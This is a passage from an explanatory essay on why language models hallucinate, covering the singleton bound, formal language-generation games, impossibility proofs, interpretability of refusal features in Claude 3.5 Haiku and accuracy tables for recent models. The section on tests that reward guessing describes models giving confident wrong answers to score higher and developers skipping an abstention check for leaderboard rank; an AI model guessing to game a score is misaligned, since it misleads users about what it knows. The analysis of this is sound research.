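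With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, about a fifth of new questions concern people who don't appear in the training data. A model that matches the text will give random dates for them and be wrong 364 times in 365, so its error rate is just under 20 per cent. The singleton rate matters only because it indicates how common such questions are. The model needn't make errors about the 2,000 people who appear once, and Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises their birthdays perfectly.

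The formal guarantee is weaker, because any sample can be unrepresentative. With N training statements and a singleton rate of s, the error rate is, with 99 per cent probability, at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues also proved that a simple memorising model with δ = 0 can keep its errors below a slightly higher figure. For s = 20 per cent, the two limits are:

| Training statements (N) | Guaranteed minimum if δ = 0 | Maximum for the memorising model |
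|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With only 10,000 statements, the lower limit is −71 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, although the memorising model should still have an error rate of about 20 per cent.

### What the proofs take for granted

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors and that its statements are independent draws from one source. Later questions must come from the same source in the same proportions. Each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer is random, with all possibilities equally likely, and is independent of the answers to other questions. Wrong answers must far outnumber valid ones, and δ must be small.

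Relaxing some of these assumptions would lead the model to make more errors. For instance, errors in the training text would probably add to the model's own. The independence assumption is more of a problem, because newspapers copy from one another and developers delete duplicates before training. Deleting the second copy of an obituary can make its subject a singleton without increasing the number of people the text never mentions, so the singleton rate of a cleaned text may be too high.

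A small δ is what Kalai and colleagues mean by calibration. It is quite a weak condition, and even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it. They have a neat argument for why pretraining should lead to it. Let T be the set of statements the judge accepts. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor f, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over the real text, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for statement x. At f = 1, it changes with f at the rate

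p̂(T) − p(T)

and the size of this difference is δ. If it isn't zero, a small change in f would lower the loss, so training still has something to gain. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI did find that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training, but it measured this on multiple-choice questions, which is a much simpler matter than free text.

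An earlier theorem covers models that write documents without being asked anything. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume that each document contains at most one fact, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. With 99 per cent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

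where n is the number of documents. If half of the lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it writes about. Miscalibration here covers many levels of probability instead of a single threshold. The theorem also requires regularity, which means that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with a weaker form of this condition becomes empty once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

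People who eat the same lunch in the same place every day violate the regularity assumption. A model can learn their habits, so Kalai and Vempala expect it to hallucinate less about their lunches. Facts that follow a rule, such as sums, are exempt from the bound for the same reason, and facts that appear many times are exempt because the model has seen them. Invented book and article references are among the most notorious hallucinations, even though references should also be exempt because authors and publishers repeat them everywhere. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause these hallucinations.

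### A date with no rule behind it

An invented birthday depends on generalisation, because the model has learned what dates look like and that people have birthdays, and it applies this to someone it has no information about. Learning these patterns better wouldn't prevent the error, because even a model that had learned every regularity in the language would still have 365 possible dates for that person. Kalai and Vempala mention that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, because they mostly produced gibberish. Later models produce plausible falsehoods because they generalise far better.

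Better generalisation also removes other kinds of error. A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words with "He", and on average it will get at least half of these sentences wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence can get them all right. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a poor model, as they do the miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK.

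The theorem is weak evidence for the identity claim. It holds whatever happens inside the network, so it can't show that inferred facts and invented dates share a mechanism. It also gives a reason to doubt the claim's second half. The memorising model puts nearly all its probability on one date for a person it has seen and spreads it evenly over the year for one it hasn't, so anybody can detect the difference by asking several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and that inconsistency was the same kind of warning.

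The theorem doesn't establish the trade-off claim either. With 20 per cent strangers, the memorising model gets 80.05 per cent of the answers right and 19.95 per cent wrong. If it answered "I don't know" to every question about a stranger, it would make no errors and lose only 0.05 percentage points of correct answers, all of them lucky guesses. It would lose no generalisation, because the facts were chosen so that none was possible. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where surnames predicted most of a stranger's attributes, the same policy would have lost many correct inferences. The loss could also be large in scientific discovery, to which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the bound. Scientists may want statements that are missing from the training data, and a model that never went beyond that data couldn't suggest them.

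### Why hallucination is avoidable

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and the first formula shows why. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to every question about a stranger's birthday, while the real text gives a date. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, so δ equals 1. The right-hand side is then negative, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but it will no longer match the training distribution.

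Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false answers. If half of the replies about strangers' birthdays in the text are "I don't know", a model that matches the text will decline half the time and make up a date the other half. It has learned how often people decline, which is unrelated to whether the model can give the correct date.

"Calibration" is an unfortunate word here. A chatbot that gives the dates it knows and declines the rest is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because its confidence agrees with how often it is right. It fails only the condition that δ be small, which would require it to state birthdays as often as the people who wrote the training text, and those people knew the birthdays. Few users would object to that failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised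 version of the argument published in *Nature*, accept that a well-behaved finished model should be poorly calibrated in their sense. (A generator that must also cover a whole language faces a separate conflict between breadth and validity.)

More data would also help. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. This is compatible with the singleton bound, since a large enough text would leave hardly any birthdays that appear only once. But the proof relies on training data that cover nearly all likely inputs, and the amount required grows with the number of possible texts. There are about 141 trillion strings of just ten letters. Kalai and Vempala add that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen only once stays about the same however large the collection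 gets.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to abstain, yet finished chatbots still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its guidelines such a reply may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies a similar pressure in later training, where human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

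The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks lower on accuracy, with 22 per cent right, but it got only 26 per cent wrong because it declined to answer the rest.

They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in the question. Here t is the level of confidence above which it should answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, which is a slip.) A model that has probability q of being right can then expect

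q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

which is positive only if q is above 0.75. Answering gains 0.6 points on average at 90 per cent confidence and loses 0.6 at 60 per cent. A blind guess at a birthday loses almost 3. With this penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini's results on SimpleQA would be worth −56 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's −201, although neither model had been warned. A model that declined every question would beat both.

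Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models. For each question, the model wrote two separate answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. The table gives the average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
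| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring the check lowers every model's score, so developers who want to rank higher on a leaderboard have a reason to leave it out. When the rule is stated, the check raises every score. But the small gains in the third column come from picking the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, which is what the check did when the question included an instruction to guess. The second column suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it. The experiment can't show whether developers would build different models if leaderboards changed their scoring.

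### Later experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem by varying how often facts appear in the training data. They began with very simple models of film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). These models choose each entry based only on the one before. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That is half of what the theorem implies for a calibrated model, but the models became less calibrated as facts seen once became more common, and the theorem allows a less calibrated model to make fewer errors.

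They then deliberately worsened the calibration of T5-small, a small language model. They trained it on invented biographies, about 28 per cent of which appeared once, and near the end of training they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent.

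Hallucination here means the share of false statements when the model can write about anyone. A model that keeps writing the few biographies it gets right will score better on this measure without becoming more accurate about anyone else. Miao and Kearns acknowledge this risk and compare it to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one of its internal features. They also leave open whether repetition would make a model worse at learning rules such as addition. The trade-off claim depends on this question, which biographies with randomly drawn details can't test.

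Other errors occur even when the model has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. One description could fit either Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein until it added that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Across 2,925 questions, eight model set-ups chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the decisive facts correctly.

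Hu and colleagues also used 500 everyday questions, on which error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. A typical trick question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequent associations in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking, which override the relevant detail. They tested this explanation only through the models' answers, without examining their internal workings.

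All of this is consistent with the singleton bound, since a lower bound leaves room for errors with other causes. But the car wash question is better evidence for the common-cause claim than any birthday question, because the association that produces the wrong answer about the car wash would have produced the right answer about a bakery.

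## Generators that learn only from correct examples

The singleton bound concerns facts that follow no rule. In other cases the valid outputs follow a rule, but the generator is given only examples of them, never the rule. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models this situation as a game without networks or probabilities, so any limit in the game comes from missing information rather than from how networks work.

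### A few rounds of the game

A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, which can be sentences, computer programs or numbers. Both players know a list, possibly infinite, of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string turns up eventually. After each one, the generator has to output a string that belongs to the secret language and that the opponent hasn't shown yet. Nobody tells the generator whether it was right. The generator wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this generation in the limit.

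Suppose the list consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the opponent has picked the multiples of 6.

| Number shown | Secret numbers still possible | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24 | multiples of 24 |
| 60 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | multiples of 12 |
| 18 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | multiples of 6 |

An output is safe if it belongs to every language that still fits the examples. A generator that produces only safe outputs never makes a mistake here, although at first it has to leave out valid numbers such as 30. From the third round on, it leaves out no valid numbers, but it has no way to confirm this because the opponent might still show a 3.

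In a second list, one language contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones. The others contain the whole numbers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up and so on. The player can still find safe outputs easily, because every number above the smallest one shown is valid. But no method can reliably work out which language the opponent picked. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the player guesses "from 0 up". Any reliable player must eventually guess this, since it could be the truth. The opponent then shows −1 and keeps counting up until the player guesses "from −1 up", then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. Over the whole game the opponent shows every whole number, so the right answer was "all whole numbers", and the player has guessed wrong infinitely often.

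In 1967 Mark Gold introduced this older problem of identifying a language from examples, and showed that it is unsolvable even for quite simple lists of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists allow it. Each language on the list must have a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller language on the list also contains in full. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough, since every other language on that list that contains 6 is larger. The set of all whole numbers has no telltale strings, because the smaller language "from −k up" also contains any given finite set of numbers if k is large enough. Most interesting lists fail Angluin's test.

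Generating from a language is much easier than identifying it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm wins their game for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples doesn't work, because if "all whole numbers" comes first, no example will ever contradict it, and the generator may produce invalid negative numbers forever.

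Their algorithm instead looks for languages that fit the examples and lie entirely inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. After t examples, it searches the first t languages and generates from the last one that qualifies. When the opponent shows a string that a language lacks, that language no longer fits. Eventually, the only languages listed before the secret language that still fit are those that contain all of it, so the secret language qualifies. Any later language that qualifies must lie inside the secret language, so all outputs from then on are valid, although the algorithm can't detect when it has reached this point.

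For some lists of languages, no output is certain to be correct, so the generator has to risk being wrong. In another of their examples, each language is a sequence with equal steps plus any finite set of other numbers, such as 100, 107, 114 and so on, together with 1, 2 and 50. A generator can take the two largest numbers it has seen and continue with the same step. In this language, it wrongly outputs 3 after seeing 1 and 2, but correctly outputs 135 after seeing 107 and 121. The same rule produced both answers, as the first half of the identity claim requires, but a person chose that rule for this particular list.

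### Covering everything valid

The winning algorithm can miss much of the secret language. If the language is "all whole numbers" and the opponent introduces the negative numbers slowly enough, the algorithm soon restricts itself to numbers above the smallest one shown so far. On other lists it generates from smaller and smaller languages, and the share of valid strings it can produce shrinks towards zero. This resembles mode collapse in image generators, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether it was necessary for avoiding errors.

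*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that a generator trained only on valid strings cannot, in most cases, be consistent and also have breadth. A generator here is a program that can produce many different strings, as a language model does when a user asks the same question repeatedly. Its range is the set of all strings it could produce. The training examples are drawn at random from a source that gives every valid string some probability. The generator is consistent if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that its range contains an invalid string or a training example approaches 0. It has breadth if the probability that its range includes every valid string not yet seen approaches 1.

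It has been proved that if nobody can identify the languages on a list, no generator in a large class can have both consistency and breadth. Consistency without breadth is possible for every list.

The whole-number list shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a generator had both properties in the original game. While the opponent shows numbers from 0 up, the generator's range must at some point become exactly the unseen numbers above 0, because the secret language might be "from 0 up". The opponent then shows −1 and waits for the range to become exactly the unseen numbers from −1 up, then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. The secret language is therefore all whole numbers, and the generator has missed almost all the negative ones infinitely often. If it had included them earlier, it would have produced invalid strings in a game where the secret language was "from −1 up".

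For other lists, identification is impossible, and the proof shows that a generator whose range is exactly the unseen part of the secret language would make it possible. With such a generator, a program could test whether any string is valid by checking whether the opponent has shown it or the generator could produce it. The program would then pick the first language on the list that agrees with these tests on the first n strings. As n grows, every wrong language listed before the right one fails some test, so the program would eventually settle on the right one. This contradicts the impossibility of identification, so no such generator can exist.

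This argument requires a way to decide whether a string is in the generator's range. For a program that writes one token at a time, one can multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens and check that the product is above zero, so the theorem covers language models. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found lists on which every algorithm fails, including algorithms whose range can't be decided. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the result to every list that fails a variant of Angluin's test.

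This is a trade-off between validity and one kind of generalisation, but both requirements are very strict. A generator fails on consistency if it gives a single invalid string a probability of even one in a trillion, and it fails on breadth if it misses a single valid string. Language models normally give every token some probability above zero, so unless a developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, every model has full breadth and fails on consistency, however good or bad it is. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that relaxing the conditions to let a generator miss finitely many valid strings doesn't help if its range eventually has to stop changing. Their theorem still provides no estimate of how often a model will be wrong.

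### Half of the language without lasting errors

Breadth looks quite different if one counts everything the generator outputs over the whole game instead of what it could output at one moment. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of the secret language in a fixed order and calculate the share of the first N strings that the generator ever produces. Their measure of breadth, the lower density, is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows.

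No generator can guarantee a density above one half, even if it knows the secret language, because the opponent can always take the next string first. Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guaranteed at least one eighth on every list while still making only finitely many mistakes. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to the maximum of one half. It also shows that if the opponent withholds part of the language forever and reveals only a subset with lower density α, the generator can still achieve α/2.

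On the whole-number list, a generator can gain a lot of breadth by risking one mistake. Suppose the opponent starts at 0 and reveals the negative numbers in the order −1, −2, −3 and so on, with positive numbers in between. A generator that gives only safe outputs never produces a negative number before the opponent does. A riskier generator guesses the next number down each time a new smallest number appears. If the secret language is all whole numbers, the riskier generator produces every negative number before the opponent does. If the language starts at −5, its only mistake is −6.

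Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that can take such risks on any list. It keeps switching to smaller languages for safety, but it also returns to exactly the secret language infinitely often, and it goes outside the secret language only finitely many times. On some lists, its current language has to keep alternating between the whole secret language and a tiny part of it.

Density measured along a single ordering can hide large gaps. For example, if a generator produces all positive whole numbers except 1,024 to 1,034, 2,048 to 2,059 and similar stretches starting at each later power of two, its density is 1, even though the gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore requires good coverage in every sufficiently large window. For some lists, any generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily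 large regions almost empty.

In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026), Kleinberg and Wei calculated the best possible local coverage for strings arranged along a line, which can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list. With two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one secret language may have to do worse for another. The windows matter in practice because language models represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, so an empty region could be a topic or style that the model neglects.

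### Deadlines

Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, object that a generator shouldn't get credit for a simple, plausible string that it produces only after a million obscure ones. They order the strings by plausibility and give each one a deadline. A string counts towards the density only if the generator produces it by its deadline.

With deadlines, the guarantee of one half no longer holds. In one example, the positive whole numbers are divided into blocks: 1, then 2–3, then 4–7, then 8–15 and so on. One language contains the first four blocks in full but only the first number of each later block, so it is 1 to 15, then 16, 32, 64 and so on. It includes 31 of the first million numbers. The next language on the list has five full blocks, the one after that has six, and so on, and a final language contains every positive whole number.

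The opponent begins by showing only numbers from the language with four full blocks. A generator that must eventually stop making mistakes has to stop producing numbers outside that language, because it might be the secret one. Suppose the generator tries 1,000 others before it stops. The opponent waits until the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed. By then the generator has produced at most 1,031 of them on time, or about 0.1 per cent. The opponent then moves on to the language with five full blocks, and so on, waiting longer each time. If this continues forever, the secret language is the one that contains every number, and the share produced on time keeps falling towards zero. Later deadlines don't help, since the opponent can wait for those too.

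To fix this, Ganju and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows Kleinberg and Wei's but never stops guessing entirely. Occasionally, it picks a language at random from a growing set of candidates and outputs the first string of that language that neither player has used. This restores a timely density of one half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position in the order, but not if they grow only linearly.

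The number of mistakes such a generator must be allowed depends on how many strings are due. Suppose the string in position i is due by step i². By step one million, 1,000 strings are due, so the generator must be allowed more than 1,000 mistakes, or more than 0.1 per cent of its outputs. By step one trillion, a million strings are due, so the allowance need only exceed 0.0001 per cent. The number of mistakes may therefore grow forever while their share of the outputs falls towards zero.

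Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a "necessary ingredient" of timely breadth, which is fair for the worst lists and a maximally unhelpful opponent. But their positive result is evidence against the trade-off claim if that claim means that useful generalisation requires some fixed percentage of false outputs.

### Adding examples of what is wrong

All these generators see only valid strings. Gold showed that the identification problem becomes solvable for every numbered list if the learner also sees invalid strings, labelled as invalid. The learner can then use the simple method that failed before and stay with the first language that fits. On the whole-number list, it can assume "all whole numbers" until it learns that, say, −9 is invalid. It then moves to the first language that fits all the labels. The labels eventually rule out every wrong language that comes before the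 right one.

Once the learner has settled on the right language, it can generate everything valid and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that negative examples remove the conflict between consistency and breadth in their random setting too, with an error probability that falls exponentially. So the conflict arises because correct examples can show that a guess is too narrow but never that it is too broad, not because the learner generalises. Wong's models had the same problem when nothing in the training data ruled out Jack and John being siblings.

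Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which marks some of a model's answers as bad. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because in Gold's setting every string eventually gets a correct label, whereas human raters see a tiny fraction of a model's outputs and sometimes approve of false ones. A label also helps only if the list of languages lets the learner draw conclusions from it. Learning that −9 is invalid rules out infinitely many languages, whereas a learner told that a stranger was not born on 3 July still has 364 possible dates to choose from.

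### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some other proofs reach broader conclusions by defining hallucination more broadly. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (not the Xu who argues from an open-ended world) defined it as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, they showed that no language model can learn all such functions, so every model must hallucinate.

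An argument of this kind can be made very simply with yes-or-no questions. For any finished model, we can define the truth as the opposite of whatever it answers. A computer can calculate this function by running the model and reversing its answer, so it is one of the possible truths, and the model is always wrong under it. Kalavasis and colleagues rightly criticise this proof for using a much stronger definition of hallucination than their own, which makes impossibility far easier to prove. The proof shows that every model would fail in some imaginable world, but this tells us very little about how it will do in ours.

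In 2025, Suzuki and colleagues replied with a proof that enough training data can make hallucination negligible, and the two results don't contradict each other. Suppose a model is wrong about every question longer than 1,000 words and right about all others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but if only one question in 100,000 is that long, its error rate is 0.001 per cent. The word "inevitable" is true in the sense that such errors always exist, but it is quite misleading about how often they occur.

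Michal Karpowicz analyses how a model combines its components to produce an answer. A perfect answer would report the model's knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than that knowledge supports, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer available. Karpowicz proves that these four properties conflict under certain conditions. In one mathematical model, the conflict arises when all the components compete to assert a fact they share. In a second, it arises when components give different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. In a simplified transformer, it always arises, but only under a particular way of accounting for each component's contribution.

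Suppose two components each give the same answer a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding their scores, as a transformer does, multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. That figure is correct if the components rely on independent evidence and the answer was as likely as not beforehand, but the extra confidence is unjustified if they rely on the same evidence. Karpowicz accepts that the size of the excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into components, and that an overconfident answer may still be true. The theorem is therefore about confidence and doesn't establish any of the three claims about true and false outputs.

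One of Karpowicz's examples also makes the conflict look less serious. A model asked how a round of trade talks ended can reply that the two countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a compromise because users may find it unsatisfying. That is the reply's only drawback, since it is true and uses everything the model knows.

### From the game to trained networks

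The results about the game hold for any procedure that turns examples into outputs. Like the singleton bound, they therefore can't be used to decide between the identity claim and the common-cause claim, and they have no bearing on damage or opacity. They are relevant to the trade-off claim, mainly because they show how much its truth depends on how breadth is defined.

They also don't reveal how much training a particular model needs. In the random setting, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that after n examples a suitable generator without breadth fails with a probability of at most

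C e^(−cn)

but the constants C and c depend on the secret language and on the source of the examples. Someone who doesn't know these can't calculate whether a thousand examples are enough or a trillion. The opponent is also far more hostile than ordinary text, which nobody arranges to mislead a particular model for as long as possible. Kalavasis and colleagues mention experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained small GPT models on artificial grammars and measured both the accuracy and the diversity of their output. They see these experiments as a sign that real models can strike a good, if imperfect, balance between the two.

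The basic game is easier than a chatbot's task in one respect, though, because the generator can choose what to write about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also considered a version with prompts, in which the opponent supplies the beginning of a string and the generator has to complete it. They proved that their algorithm can be adapted to win this version too, provided every possible language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. But the generator may still have to guess after any fixed number of examples, even if there are only two possible languages. Suppose both languages contain every string of a's and b's that begins with a. One also contains the strings of odd length that begin with b, and the other contains those of even length. The opponent can show a million strings that begin with a and then ask for one that begins with b. The generator then has to guess between odd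 and even length, because the examples fit both languages equally well and the rules don't allow it to decline.

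## Language models that decline to answer

In that game the generator must guess, but a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. The practical question is whether a model can decline when it would otherwise invent an answer, and still answer new questions it can work out.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a mechanism that does part of this job, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chatbots, by breaking its activity down into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something a person can usually name, such as basketball or an unfamiliar surname. They then traced how features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced an answer.

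The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the chatbot a question. A famous name activates other features, labelled "known answer", which suppress the "can't answer" features. Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

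Lindsey and colleagues then activated the "known answer" features by hand during the question about Batkin, and the model stated that he plays chess. When they suppressed the features, it declined to answer.

The model can make the same mistake without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. This probably happened because Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model can't recall any of his papers. Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact about that person.

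So one part of the network supplies an answer and another part affects whether the model gives it. This counts against the simplest form of the trade-off claim, since the model can withhold the answer "chess" for Batkin and still answer "basketball" for Jordan. It doesn't count against the common-cause claim, because the same route may lead from Jordan's name to basketball and from Batkin's name to chess. The evidence comes from a handful of questions, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

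### Warnings that hardly reach the output

Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons reliably predict when it will hallucinate, according to *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026). The same neurons contribute to over-compliance, which means going along with a user when the model shouldn't, for example by accepting a false premise. They already exist after pretraining, before developers turn the model into a chatbot.

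If a few neurons can predict hallucinations, then hallucinations and correct answers differ inside the network, contrary to the second half of the identity claim. But the link with over-compliance suggests that these neurons affect whether the model attempts an answer, rather than which answer it gives. A willingness to attempt answers is also useful for new sums, so the finding leaves the common-cause claim open.

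Ruscio and Thompson's own study asks why a model would answer at all if it can detect its own uncertainty. They used 500 factual questions, on which the models were more than 85 per cent accurate, and 2,000 impossible ones, which left out necessary information or assumed something false. A further set of hard questions had an accuracy of only 20 to 30 per cent. For each layer, they averaged the network's activity over the factual questions (μ_F) and over the uncertain ones (μ_U). The direction from one average to the other is

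b = (μ_U − μ_F)/‖μ_U − μ_F‖

The two kinds of question were well separated inside every language model examined. Activity for uncertain questions also varied in two to three times as many independent directions as activity for the other kind.

Very little of this difference affected the answers. The last step in a language model multiplies its internal activity by a matrix to give every token a score. Suppose the matrix gives one internal direction a weight of 5 and another a weight of 0.01. A change of 10 units then shifts a token's score by 50 in the first direction and by 0.1 in the second. Ruscio and Thompson found that the uncertainty signal lies mostly in directions with small weights. The 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 was slightly more confident on impossible questions (0.268 on their measure) than on factual ones (0.251). Llama 3.1's confidence fell from 0.047 on factual questions to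 0.022 on impossible ones, so some of the signal does affect its output.

Uncertain questions also don't produce a single shared state that training could link to the words "I don't know". Near the boundary between the two kinds of question, the activity often fell into more than 100 separate clusters.

To test their explanation, Ruscio and Thompson built a bypass in two models with 3 billion weights each. A simple classifier read the activity in a middle layer and estimated the probability P that the question was an uncertain one. The program then changed the score of a word such as "unsure":

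new score = old score + γP

where γ is a number that the experimenter chooses. This restored refusals. With a large enough γ it could hardly fail to, so the more important figure is how many good answers the bypass blocks. If "unsure" normally trails the best answer by 8 points, a γ of 10 makes the model decline whenever P is above 0.8. A γ of 20 makes it decline whenever P is above 0.4, and more right answers will disappear along with the wrong ones.

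The two models had only been pretrained, and ordinary text does little to train a network to connect its uncertainty to refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been trained further as a chatbot, did have this connection. The findings of the two studies are therefore quite compatible. The uncertainty signal forms early, and later training can connect it to refusal.

Separating factual from impossible questions is fairly easy. People can see that a question about the first king of the United States is faulty without trying to answer it. It is much harder to tell which of two ordinary questions about obscure people a model will get wrong.

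### Accuracy and refusals in late 2026

The best current figures on such questions come from a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it because most tests reward guessing. It covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and it penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

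wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

Right answers don't appear in this formula. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets ten wrong and declines ten has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent, although only a tenth of its replies are false. The test also has a net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The table combines the current results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

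| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Refusals and partly right answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 50 |

Fable's hallucination rate can be calculated from its net score of 67, and Opus's accuracy from its net score of 48. Because the published figures are rounded, Fable's rate could be anywhere between 51 and 63 per cent.

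In this table, higher accuracy doesn't always come with more wrong answers, even though the hallucination rate rises with accuracy. Fable gives 14 more right answers per 100 questions than Opus and about five fewer wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is no lower because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model fails to get right, and Fable has far fewer of those. The questions it misses are probably harder too.

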